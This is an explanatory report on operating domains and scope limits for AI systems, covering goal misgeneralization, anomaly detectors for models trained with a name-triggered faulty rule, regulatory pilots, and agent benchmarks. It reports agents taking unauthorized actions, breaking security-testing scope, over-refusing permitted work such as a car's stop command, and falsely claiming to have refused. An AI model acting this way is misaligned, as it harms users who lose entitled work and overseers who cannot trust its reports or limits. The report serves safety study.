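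Designers who do suspect the coin's position can instead vary it in training. A little variation was enough in CoinRun, so an ODD would be most useful as a stopgap until the new training is finished, or where the relevant situations are too rare or dangerous to train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on the relevant situations once they have found them. For cases where none are available before release, they point to asking for help, which in CoinRun worked no better than asking at random times.

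Designers can sometimes find the missing feature by examining what the agent has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid game in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The learned policy was a decision tree small enough to read, and its rules plainly suited only that layout. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. This may be a capability failure rather than a wrong goal by Shah and colleagues' definition, but a designer who read the tree would have known which positions to hold fixed in an ODD. Predictions from an agent's training history, such as Brown and Young's, could provide similar hints for networks that nobody can read.

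### Noticing a shift and separating two goals

Whether a monitor detects a shift has little to do with whether the shift separates the intended goal from the proxy. The table combines the two questions for a CoinRun agent that requests help when its observations or level of uncertainty is unusual.

| | Both goals call for the same behavior | The goals call for different behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor notices** | The background has a new pattern, but the coin is still at the wall. The agent would have succeeded without help. | The agent has passed the coin and reached the wall. It becomes unsure and asks for help, but late. |
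| **Monitor doesn't notice** | The level is new but comes from the training generator. The agent gets the coin as usual. | The coin is on a ledge halfway along. The agent runs past it. |

The new background is an invented example, but experiments support the other three cells. New levels are harmless only after varied training. In *Understanding RL Vision*, agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new ones, while agents trained on 100 levels completed less than 65%.

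A monitor that receives only the inputs can't distinguish the two columns. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had wanted an agent that reaches the end of the level, and had put the coin there only as a marker. The training levels, the rewards and every detector score would be the same, but the coin on the ledge would belong in the left column, because running past it would be correct. The correct column depends on what the designers want, and they have to supply that information through an expert's answers, a written rule or further training.

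Help that addresses only the agent's competence can make things worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning that methods which keep a system capable under shift, without correcting its goal, make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. If the expert helped the CoinRun agent only with monsters and lava, the agent would reach the right-hand wall more reliably and still leave the coin behind.

### Language models that switch to a faulty rule

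A detector might do better if pursuing the wrong goal changed a model's internal activity. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, created such a case by training two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

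The best detector, which used unlabeled test questions, reached an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. No detector worked for every model and task. Detection was generally easiest on arithmetic. On other subjects, the scores for Llama were all below 0.8 and often close to chance.

For Mistral, the best detector did nearly as well (0.93) on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. This is encouraging because a detector could reveal a faulty rule before the rule causes an error. But the detector may have been partly responding to the names. The original test used one name for each role, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each role, detection usually became harder, often much harder.

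These models also differ from the CoinRun agent in having both a correct way of answering and a faulty one. This makes detection easier, because the detector learns what is normal only from the correct one. The CoinRun agent was already running to the wall in training, so a detector would learn to treat its wrong goal as normal. Looking for departures from normal operation can reveal a switch to a faulty rule, but it is poorly suited to finding a goal that was wrong all along.

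A model may also detect a shift that its monitor misses. If it can tell testing from use, it can change its behavior in response, much as an agent in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) stops relying on a wind gauge once it learns that the gauge has jammed.

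## Specifying an operational design domain for a general-purpose model

In CoinRun, a useful operational design domain (ODD) depended on one condition that designers were unlikely to list. The problem is larger for a general-purpose model, which has no single fixed use. Engineers writing an ODD for a car can start from roads, weather and traffic, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that drafts contracts, answers medical questions and writes code.

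### Khlaaf's operating envelope

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf objects that most AI audits examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how likely and how severe that harm is, both of which depend on the use. For example, an invented court case is harmless in a novel but could do great damage in a legal brief. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that its risk is "intractable" to assess until someone specifies an operating envelope.

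Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. They have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle, so it would be odd to require that a model be evaluated for every conceivable task before approving it for one. This is a good argument against certifying a model for everything. But an aircraft is much easier to confine to its approved use than a general-purpose model, because a user can give the model a different task by typing a sentence.

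Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, since it concerns whether a system does what people intended. Safety concerns whether the system causes harm, which it can do while working as intended. On this view, even a well-aligned model needs an operating envelope.

The envelope has five categories, and Khlaaf invites organizations to add more.

| Category | What it covers | Entries | Examples |
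|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | 17 | Health, law, finance |
| Users | People in any role around the system | 8 | End user, data subject, human in the loop |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard arises | 6 | Data, model, interface |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that can expose people to unfair harm | 19 | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | What an organization could lose | 7 | Data, money, computing power |

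An assessor chooses an application, then goes through the other categories looking for hazards, including those that arise when the categories interact. In one of Khlaaf's examples, somebody uses a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin, but its training data don't properly represent some groups. The entry lists human health, end user, training data, race, and data. Khlaaf rates the potential effect, a missed cancer, as critical (the second of four severity levels) and probable (the second of five frequency levels).

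### How fast the combinations multiply

Taking one entry from each category gives 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations. Splitting "human in the loop" into its nine roles and the six vectors into their 17 subdivisions raises the total to 614,992. People have more than one protected characteristic, and counting pairs as well as single characteristics makes either total ten times larger.

Even one application has 6,384 combinations at the coarser level, which would take one person about six months to assess at ten minutes each. But an assessor could quickly dismiss many of them as irrelevant, and a driving ODD with ten attributes can easily have a million combinations too. The breadth of the entries is a bigger problem. "Human health" is a single application in this list, but it includes both reminding patients of appointments and deciding whether someone with chest pain needs an ambulance.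 An assessor would have to divide it into much smaller tasks before the risk ratings were meaningful.

The categories also serve a different purpose from the attributes of a driving ODD. Application and some of the user roles describe conditions that a designer could permit or forbid, while the other categories mostly describe where a hazard arises and who or what it harms. A driving ODD can exclude fog, but a skin-cancer service would be discriminating if it refused patients with darker skin because its training data underrepresents them. More representative training data would be a better remedy.

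Khlaaf's taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist for finding hazards than as a rule for when a system may run. It doesn't set permitted operating ranges, provide a method for detecting when a system has left them, or define an equivalent of a minimal risk condition. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate a hazard's likelihood, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

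### No single purpose

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that when a system has a specific function, engineers can predict its hazards from that function and the place where it will run. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider everything people might ask it to do, everywhere they might use it.

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The ODD then belongs to the application, so two products built on the same model have different ODDs. The car industry also has a way to analyze a part before anyone knows where it will be used. The standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that this analysis is difficult in practice even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel,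 a motor on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analyzing all the possible arrangements is harder than analyzing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Writing a separate ODD for each application works when a company builds a product with a definite job. It doesn't help much with a public chatbot, where each user decides what the job is. The company could list forbidden uses, but everything it didn't think to forbid would be permitted. A driving ODD, by contrast, permits operation only under the conditions its designers have listed.

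### Conditions that no sensor measures

The safety of an answer about drug doses may depend on whether the person asking is a nurse or someone in distress, and on whether anybody will check the answer before acting on it. Lidar can estimate visibility in meters, but no instrument measures these conditions, so software has to infer them from the conversation, usually with another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a guard that checks a language model for racial bias. If the data don't record race, the guard may need its own machine-learning component to infer it. The guard then has some of the same weaknesses as the model it monitors.

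One reply is to define the domain by conditions that ordinary software can check. Bloomfield and Rushby propose this for self-driving cars, using what they call micro-ODDs, a term from earlier work. They want a simple, conventionally engineered guard that can override the AI. But a single guard for all circumstances would intervene too often and too crudely, for instance by braking hard. They therefore suggest several guards, each for a small set of circumstances:

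- In traffic, a guard uses forward-looking radar and emergency braking.
- On a highway, another guard uses cameras with non-AI software to look further ahead, and intervenes by controlling speed.
- A detector recognizes which circumstances the car is in and selects the guard. They think this task may be simple enough to do without AI.

The same idea could work for some language-model products. In a hypothetical banking assistant, the screen a customer has open could select the guard. On the payments screen, the guard would allow transfers only to saved recipients and below a fixed amount. On the help screen, it would block all transfers. The bank's software can determine with certainty which screen is open, without interpreting the conversation. But the guard restricts only transfers. The assistant could still give bad financial advice on the help screen, and no comparably simple check would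 catch it.

### Unknown users

A language model's users supply most of its input, whereas a robotaxi's passengers have little influence on how it drives. Some users deliberately try to get the model to do things outside its purpose. McDermid and colleagues add that users can adapt some general-purpose models after release, so the developer may not know what system is in use. Checking a user's identity or profession helps, but a real pharmacist can still ask for something harmful.

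A product can also rely on what somebody else has already established about the user. Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, handles only renewals. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* says patients can use it to refill 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies of drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes. A licensed clinician must have prescribed the drug before. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds checks on the patient's identity and prescription, and excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans. A clinician has already decided that a patient needs insulin, for example, so the AI doesn't have to work that out from a conversation. But the patient's health may have changed since then, which an old prescription can't show.

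### Harms that come with the model's abilities

Some dangers depend less on the application than on what the model can do. McDermid and colleagues call the study of these dangers "upstream" safety. It includes studying, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. Developers look for such abilities with standard tests and red teams, experts who try to make the model misbehave.

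An operational design domain (ODD) is a tool for "downstream" safety, which assesses a finished system in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against frail residents. In a factory, the most important control on the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

An ODD can block some upstream harms. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical-advice system has no need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so engineers should make such queries impossible. But this restriction doesn't remove the ability from the model itself. The same model may also be available through a general chatbot, and thieves could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

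Downstream safety also has much stricter targets. McDermid and colleagues cite limits of one unsafe failure per million hours, or stricter, whereas tens of percent of attempts to get around a language model's safeguards succeeded in the tests they considered. They argue that these rates must be compared in context. A recipe assistant that users can provoke into swearing is a nuisance, but the same success rate would be unacceptable if users were seeking instructions for making a weapon.

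McDermid and colleagues propose a research program to connect the two approaches by turning general weaknesses into specific questions about an application. For distribution shift, one such question is whether a car developed for French roads would misread German signs. A model developer's tests could identify the general weakness, and the carmaker would investigate its effects. Developers would need to share their findings in a form that other engineers could use.

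### A language model in a car

Carmakers are already experimenting with language models they didn't train. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the vehicle. They tried four general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

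One model refused an instruction to stop. This is such an ordinary driving command that an ODD based on road type, speed and weather would not have prevented the failure. Feakins and colleagues attribute it to over-refusal, the tendency of some models to decline harmless requests, which comes from the developer's training. Some models also took many seconds to respond, and a car at 65 mph travels 29 meters every second. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often they would occur in everyday driving.

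The carmaker has to answer for the car but can't inspect the model's training. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) argues that developing general-purpose AI can be too complex for established safety methods, which assume a specific context.

AI developers have borrowed one of those methods, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on tests just before release. Aircraft are safe largely because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An ODD can specify the operating environment for a product's safety case, but it can't make up for missing evidence about how someone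 else trained the model.

### Operating envelopes for agents

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a robot's motors. Access to tools creates new dangers but also makes part of the ODD easier to write, because a list of permitted actions is much easier to enforce than a list of permitted topics.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an agent's ODD as a certified set of states of the world. The set covers physical surroundings, sensors and visibility, context such as time and occupancy, authorization, and social rules such as privacy. They distinguish this from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which can't establish whether the current situation is one in which the agent may act. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" limits how freely the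 agent can act:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint.

In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home. The second layer checks the surroundings, blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, and limits the robot's speed in the dim corridor to Room 12. The third layer controls the robot's movements and triggers replanning when it detects rearranged furniture in Room 18. If conditions fall outside the ODD, the system restricts the plan, hands over to a person or goes to a minimal risk condition.

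Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three layers do their jobs. The probability that all three do is then at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 99% for each layer, the bound guarantees 97%. It doesn't require failures to be independent, but it does require reliable estimates of the three probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are hard to obtain, partly because a language model can produce different plans from the same instruction. The estimates also have to be redone if the developer updates the model. Their position paper illustrates the proposal with the care-home robot but doesn't test it.

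Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose an envelope for office work that specifies permitted actions, subject areas, rules that must always hold, applicable regulations and a level of autonomy. They apply it to an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial company.

- It may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report and refer cases to a person. It may not approve loans or make trades.
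- It works only on money laundering, customer identity and sanctions.
- It must always verify identity before account access, and never tell customers that it has reported them.
- US financial regulations constrain its decisions.
- It acts independently within these bounds, but must refer a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold.

Conventional software can enforce the first item by withholding the tools for loans and trades. The last item is weaker because it works only if the agent becomes less confident when it is wrong, and the CoinRun agent stayed confident as it passed the coin.

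An agent can also fail without leaving its envelope. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which a screening agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty conversion rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Checking names was the agent's job, so no limit on its actions or subject areas would have prevented the error. The bank's simulated tests did reveal the faulty rule.

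Tuan and Sanyal generate test cases from a formal description of an industry and its regulations to find such faults before release. In a pilot with 1,800 test cases, their method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a method based on invented customer types. Its advantage over asking a language model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half the requirements had no test case, so a certificate based on these tests would have described a wider envelope than the tests covered.

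### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Lenhart, Adams and colleagues explain in a guide to legal definitions for Aspen Digital that the European Commission built its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act around a system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The intended purpose resembles an ODD and helps determine which duties apply. For example, a system for grading students is high-risk.

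After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to fit models with many changing purposes into this framework. They added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which apply however the models are used. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing, risk reduction, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity. Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This roughly matches the division McDermid and colleagues describe between upstream duties for the model and downstream duties for its applications.

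The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk systems are the part of the Act that most resembles an ODD, but their main duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

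Under the Act, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become its provider. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who decides to evaluate students with a language model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have to produce risk-management documents for a model that neither can examine. Making the developer responsible is also a problem, because the developer can't foresee every such use. If it trained a separate version for each one, the versions would no longer be general-purpose.

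The Act normally requires the original provider to help the new provider with documentation, but not if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk system. A company can therefore reduce its duties by stating a limit, even if its software doesn't enforce it. Similarly, drivers could switch on Tesla's Autopilot on roads outside its stated domain.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

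Utah can approve narrow uses of AI one at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes agreements that temporarily change how a rule applies to one AI product, under supervision. The office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant them.

In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

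The table compares the pilot with a driving ODD.

| Part of a driving ODD | In the Utah pilot |
|---|---|
| A stated task | Present: first prescriptions for acne |
| Limits on place and time | Present: Utah, for 12 months |
| Limits on what the system does | Present: a short list of topical treatments |
| Measurement of conditions | Weak: the AI evaluates the symptoms without an in-person visit |
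| Safe fallback | Easy to provide: issue no prescription and refer the patient to a doctor |
| Tests across the permitted conditions | Partial: the review stages count patients, not kinds of case |
| Enforcement | Present: the legal relief covers only the agreed use |

The list of treatments is probably the strongest safeguard. Ordinary software can reject any output that isn't on the list, whatever kind of model produced it and whatever the patient typed. Like a speed limit for a car, the list also limits the severity of mistakes, since a wrong skin cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong heart drug.

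Measuring the conditions is much harder. The domain covers patients with acne, but the AI itself has to judge whether a patient has it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the platform evaluates symptoms without an in-person visit. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne treatments irritate it. If the AI mistakes rosacea for acne, it has left its domain without detecting this and will prescribe from the permitted list as usual. After the first 100 patients, no physician has to approve the prescription before the patient receives it.

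The review stages provide little evidence about rare problems. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A condition that affects 1 patient in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Those limits may be acceptable for skin creams, but they would not be for drugs where one mistake could kill.

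The pilot's boundary also has legal force. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company gets relief from existing rules "solely as outlined in the Proposal", which includes its safety protocol. Other laws still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can seek remedies under them. The company therefore has a reason to keep the AI within the agreed use. Tesla lacked that reason when it let drivers use Autopilot on other roads. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

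Limiting a model to a narrow domain doesn't settle whether the state should allow the use. The Doctronic pilot excluded new prescriptions and controlled substances, yet Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending it in April 2026, about three months after it began. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making that recommendation, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department replied the next day, and less than six months later the state allowed Nolla's AI to write new prescriptions, which Doctronic's could not.

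## Keeping a general-purpose model inside its assigned domain

A written domain limits a model only if something enforces it. For example, a bank may want an assistant built on a general-purpose model to explain fees and check balances, but not to write poems, diagnose rashes or send money to strangers. Researchers use the term "scoping" for making a general-purpose model serve one assigned purpose and decline everything else. Some papers call off-topic requests, meaning those outside the assigned purpose, "out-of-domain" (OOD), but most of these requests are not out-of-distribution. Text about poems and rashes is common in internet training data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept requests about them.

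Developers have four main means of enforcement, and each inspects something different.

| Means | What it inspects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, usually in a system prompt that the developer places before the conversation | The whole conversation, as the model interprets it | The model can misread or disregard them |
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse | The request, through the model's changed parameters | Refusal may not extend to new kinds of request |
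| A separate classifier | The request, the answer or the model's internal activity | It makes mistakes in both directions |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Each action the model attempts | They don't cover what the model writes |

### Instructions and training

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of scoping methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They chose a few permitted tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and tried to make small open models refuse everything else. They tested instructions, fine-tuning, a classifier based on the model's internal activity, and a method called Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers keeps the model's internal activity nearly unchanged on permitted tasks but pushes it far from normal on off-topic ones, so that the model can no longer produce a useful answer.

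Instructions alone were not enough to keep the model inside its domain. In one experiment, the model was supposed to do six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and writing stories, and all the off-topic training examples were math problems or program execution. Yunis and colleagues then tested it on other kinds of off-topic requests, such as recipes. With instructions alone, the model refused 42% of these. After fine-tuning it refused only 28%, compared with 79% for Circuit Breakers and 91% for the classifier. But the classifier also refused 19% of permitted requests, compared with 1% for the fine-tuned model.

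The fine-tuned model did refuse 95% of new math and programming requests. Its training examples were consistent with both "refuse math and programming" and "refuse everything outside the six tasks", much as CoinRun's training levels were consistent with both running right and getting the coin. More varied training data helped in both cases. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best results when the off-topic examples came from many kinds of task, while Circuit Breakers did relatively better when they came from few. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

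Circuit Breakers also held up better when users tried to get around the limit. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity only near the end of the prompt, whereas Circuit Breakers changed it throughout, which may leave fewer gaps to exploit. But the method was hard to tune, and small changes in training length could drastically change its performance.

Changing a model's internal activations to make it refuse off-topic questions can easily make it refuse on-topic ones too. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) shifted the activations of small vision-language models towards refusal. The models then refused 95% of off-topic questions, but also 97% of on-topic ones. Adding a learned gate that left activations unchanged for on-topic questions cut refusals of those questions to 0.5% without reducing refusals of off-topic ones.

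### Twenty-one assigned purposes

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well larger models keep to a purpose assigned by a system prompt. They wrote 21 prompts for assistants that help with areas such as banking, medical appointments and human resources. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, gave examples, and supplied a standard reply to off-topic questions. For each purpose and each of three languages, the benchmark has 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions, and each off-topic question has a plain and a disguised version.

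The score combines AR, the percentage of on-topic questions that the model accepts, with RR, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. It is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × AR × RR / (AR + RR)

The open model Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions in English, which is its AR. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of disguised ones, so its RR, the average of the two, is 64.01. The score is the harmonic mean of AR and RR, 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / 163.06, or about 77.8. This is lower than their ordinary average of 81.5 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower rate. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0.

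Lei and colleagues ran the full benchmark on 20 open models and tested six closed ones in English. The table gives some of the English results, and all values except the score are percentages.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
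| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the differences are still informative. Mistral scored slightly higher than Qwen-3 even though it refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions, which few businesses would accept. Whether a model refuses plain off-topic questions is also a weak predictor of how it handles disguised ones.

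Even the best rates leave many errors at scale. An assistant with Claude Opus 4.1's rates that received a million questions a month, 5% of them off-topic, would answer about 2,400 off-topic questions and refuse about 1,800 legitimate ones. Errors may also cluster within a conversation. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for others fell from 69% to 3%.

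A short reminder can help some models a good deal. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to focus on its system prompt, Llama-3.3's score rose from 53.9 to 95.0, and it still accepted 98.3% of on-topic questions. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much worse because, although it refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, it accepted only 57% of on-topic questions, down from 97%.

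Lei and colleagues argue that a model that answers a harmless but forbidden question can't reliably stay within its domain and may also fail in more serious ways. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it. A banking assistant that explains photosynthesis might still refuse to make an unauthorized transfer. To test the claim, researchers have to give the model tools and observe how it uses them.

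### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent leaves its domain through its actions, which may look helpful. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent makes a sensible list, but it has already deleted some of them. She loses nothing important, so a test that checks only for harm would pass the agent.

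Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents that overstepped and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the user didn't authorize. The agent can take those actions in the test environment, but it never needs them to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions.

Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something on the unauthorized list. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high.

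In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures, such as misleading details in the agent's files or messages, caused more overstepping than malicious instructions planted there (23.5% versus 17.6%). Developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The gap persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to recognize. An agent also has to ask at the right moment for the answer to help, unlike the CoinRun agent, which asked for help only at the wall.

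The 19.2% rate isn't an estimate for everyday use. The tasks come from known failures and put pressure on the agent, which probably raises the rate. But the benchmark counts only the actions listed for each task, so it misses any other kind of overstepping.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the agent can reach its goal only by breaking the rules. Its 30 tasks are security-testing exercises, in which a client hires someone to look for weaknesses in certain systems and forbids them to touch others. The agent is asked to recover a code, which is always outside the permitted systems. The right behavior is to search only the permitted systems and stop when the code isn't there.

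Eight models each tried the tasks without a scope limit, to measure ability, and then with one. Depending on the model, the agent stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of limited runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most capable, recovering the code in 81.1% of unlimited runs, and it stayed in scope in 70.0% of limited runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearly as capable, at 71.1%, but stayed in scope in only 34.4% of limited runs. Trinity Large Thinking had the best adherence but recovered the code in only 12.2% of unlimited runs, so it may have stayed in scope partly because it couldn't find a way out.

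Checking only the final result would have missed most violations. Caldwell and colleagues counted 558 runs that broke the limit, and in 331 of them the agent never submitted the code. Some agents found the code, apparently realized they had gone too far, and did not submit it. A language model identified these 331 runs from the record of the agents' actions. A blind check by an expert suggests that the model missed few or no violations but flagged some runs that had stayed within the limit.

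The clients' limits came in two versions, a casual message and a formal document with numbered rules. The formal version made no consistent difference. Caldwell and colleagues regard the violation rates they measured as an upper bound, because real tasks usually offer a permitted route to the goal. Dead ends can still happen, though, and an agent can't know in advance whether a permitted route exists.

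### The cost in refused work

A developer can always reduce violations by making an agent more cautious, so a violation rate means little unless we also know how much legitimate work the agent refuses. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measures both with 4,000 tasks in groups of four. The tasks in a group share tools and a workflow but differ in whether they look risky and whether they are authorized. In an invented example, deleting a customer's records looks risky but is authorized if the customer asked for it, while a routine cleanup looks safe but is unauthorized if the files belong to someone else.

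GPT-5.5 avoided unauthorized actions in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but weren't permitted. It completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were permitted. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. The open model Kimi K3 did better than either on balance, with 99.5% and 58.7%.

An agent can fail an authorized task because it lacks skill or because it is too cautious. Comparing two versions of Qwen3.8-27B helps distinguish these causes. The ordinary version completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%, so most of the ordinary version's failures were probably due to caution. Without that caution, the uncensored version safely handled 66.4% of unauthorized tasks, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version.

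An agent can get better at completing authorized tasks and at blocking unauthorized actions at the same time. Yang and colleagues trained a small additional model that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has found out so far. Across ten combinations of model and harness, it raised the completion rate for authorized tasks that looked risky by 18.2 percentage points on average, and the blocking rate for unauthorized actions by 5.4 points. Facts such as who owns a file often emerge only during the work, so decisions based on how a request sounds will block some authorized actions and allow some unauthorized ones.

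These agents seem far more obedient than those in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the benchmarks test different things. The unauthorized tasks in *AgentBoundary* are disguised versions of harmful requests, which safety training covers extensively. In the email example, the user has good intentions and the agent does slightly more than the user asked. Zhang and colleagues suspect that current training teaches agents to avoid harm more than to respect the limits of a user's request.

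Agents also have to recognize when a legitimate task has become impossible or unwise. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a contradiction between two records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%.

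The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They did fairly well when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted. When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the decisive information, so a better sensor would not have prevented them. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the model took the action and then claimed to have refused.

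### Rules in software outside the model

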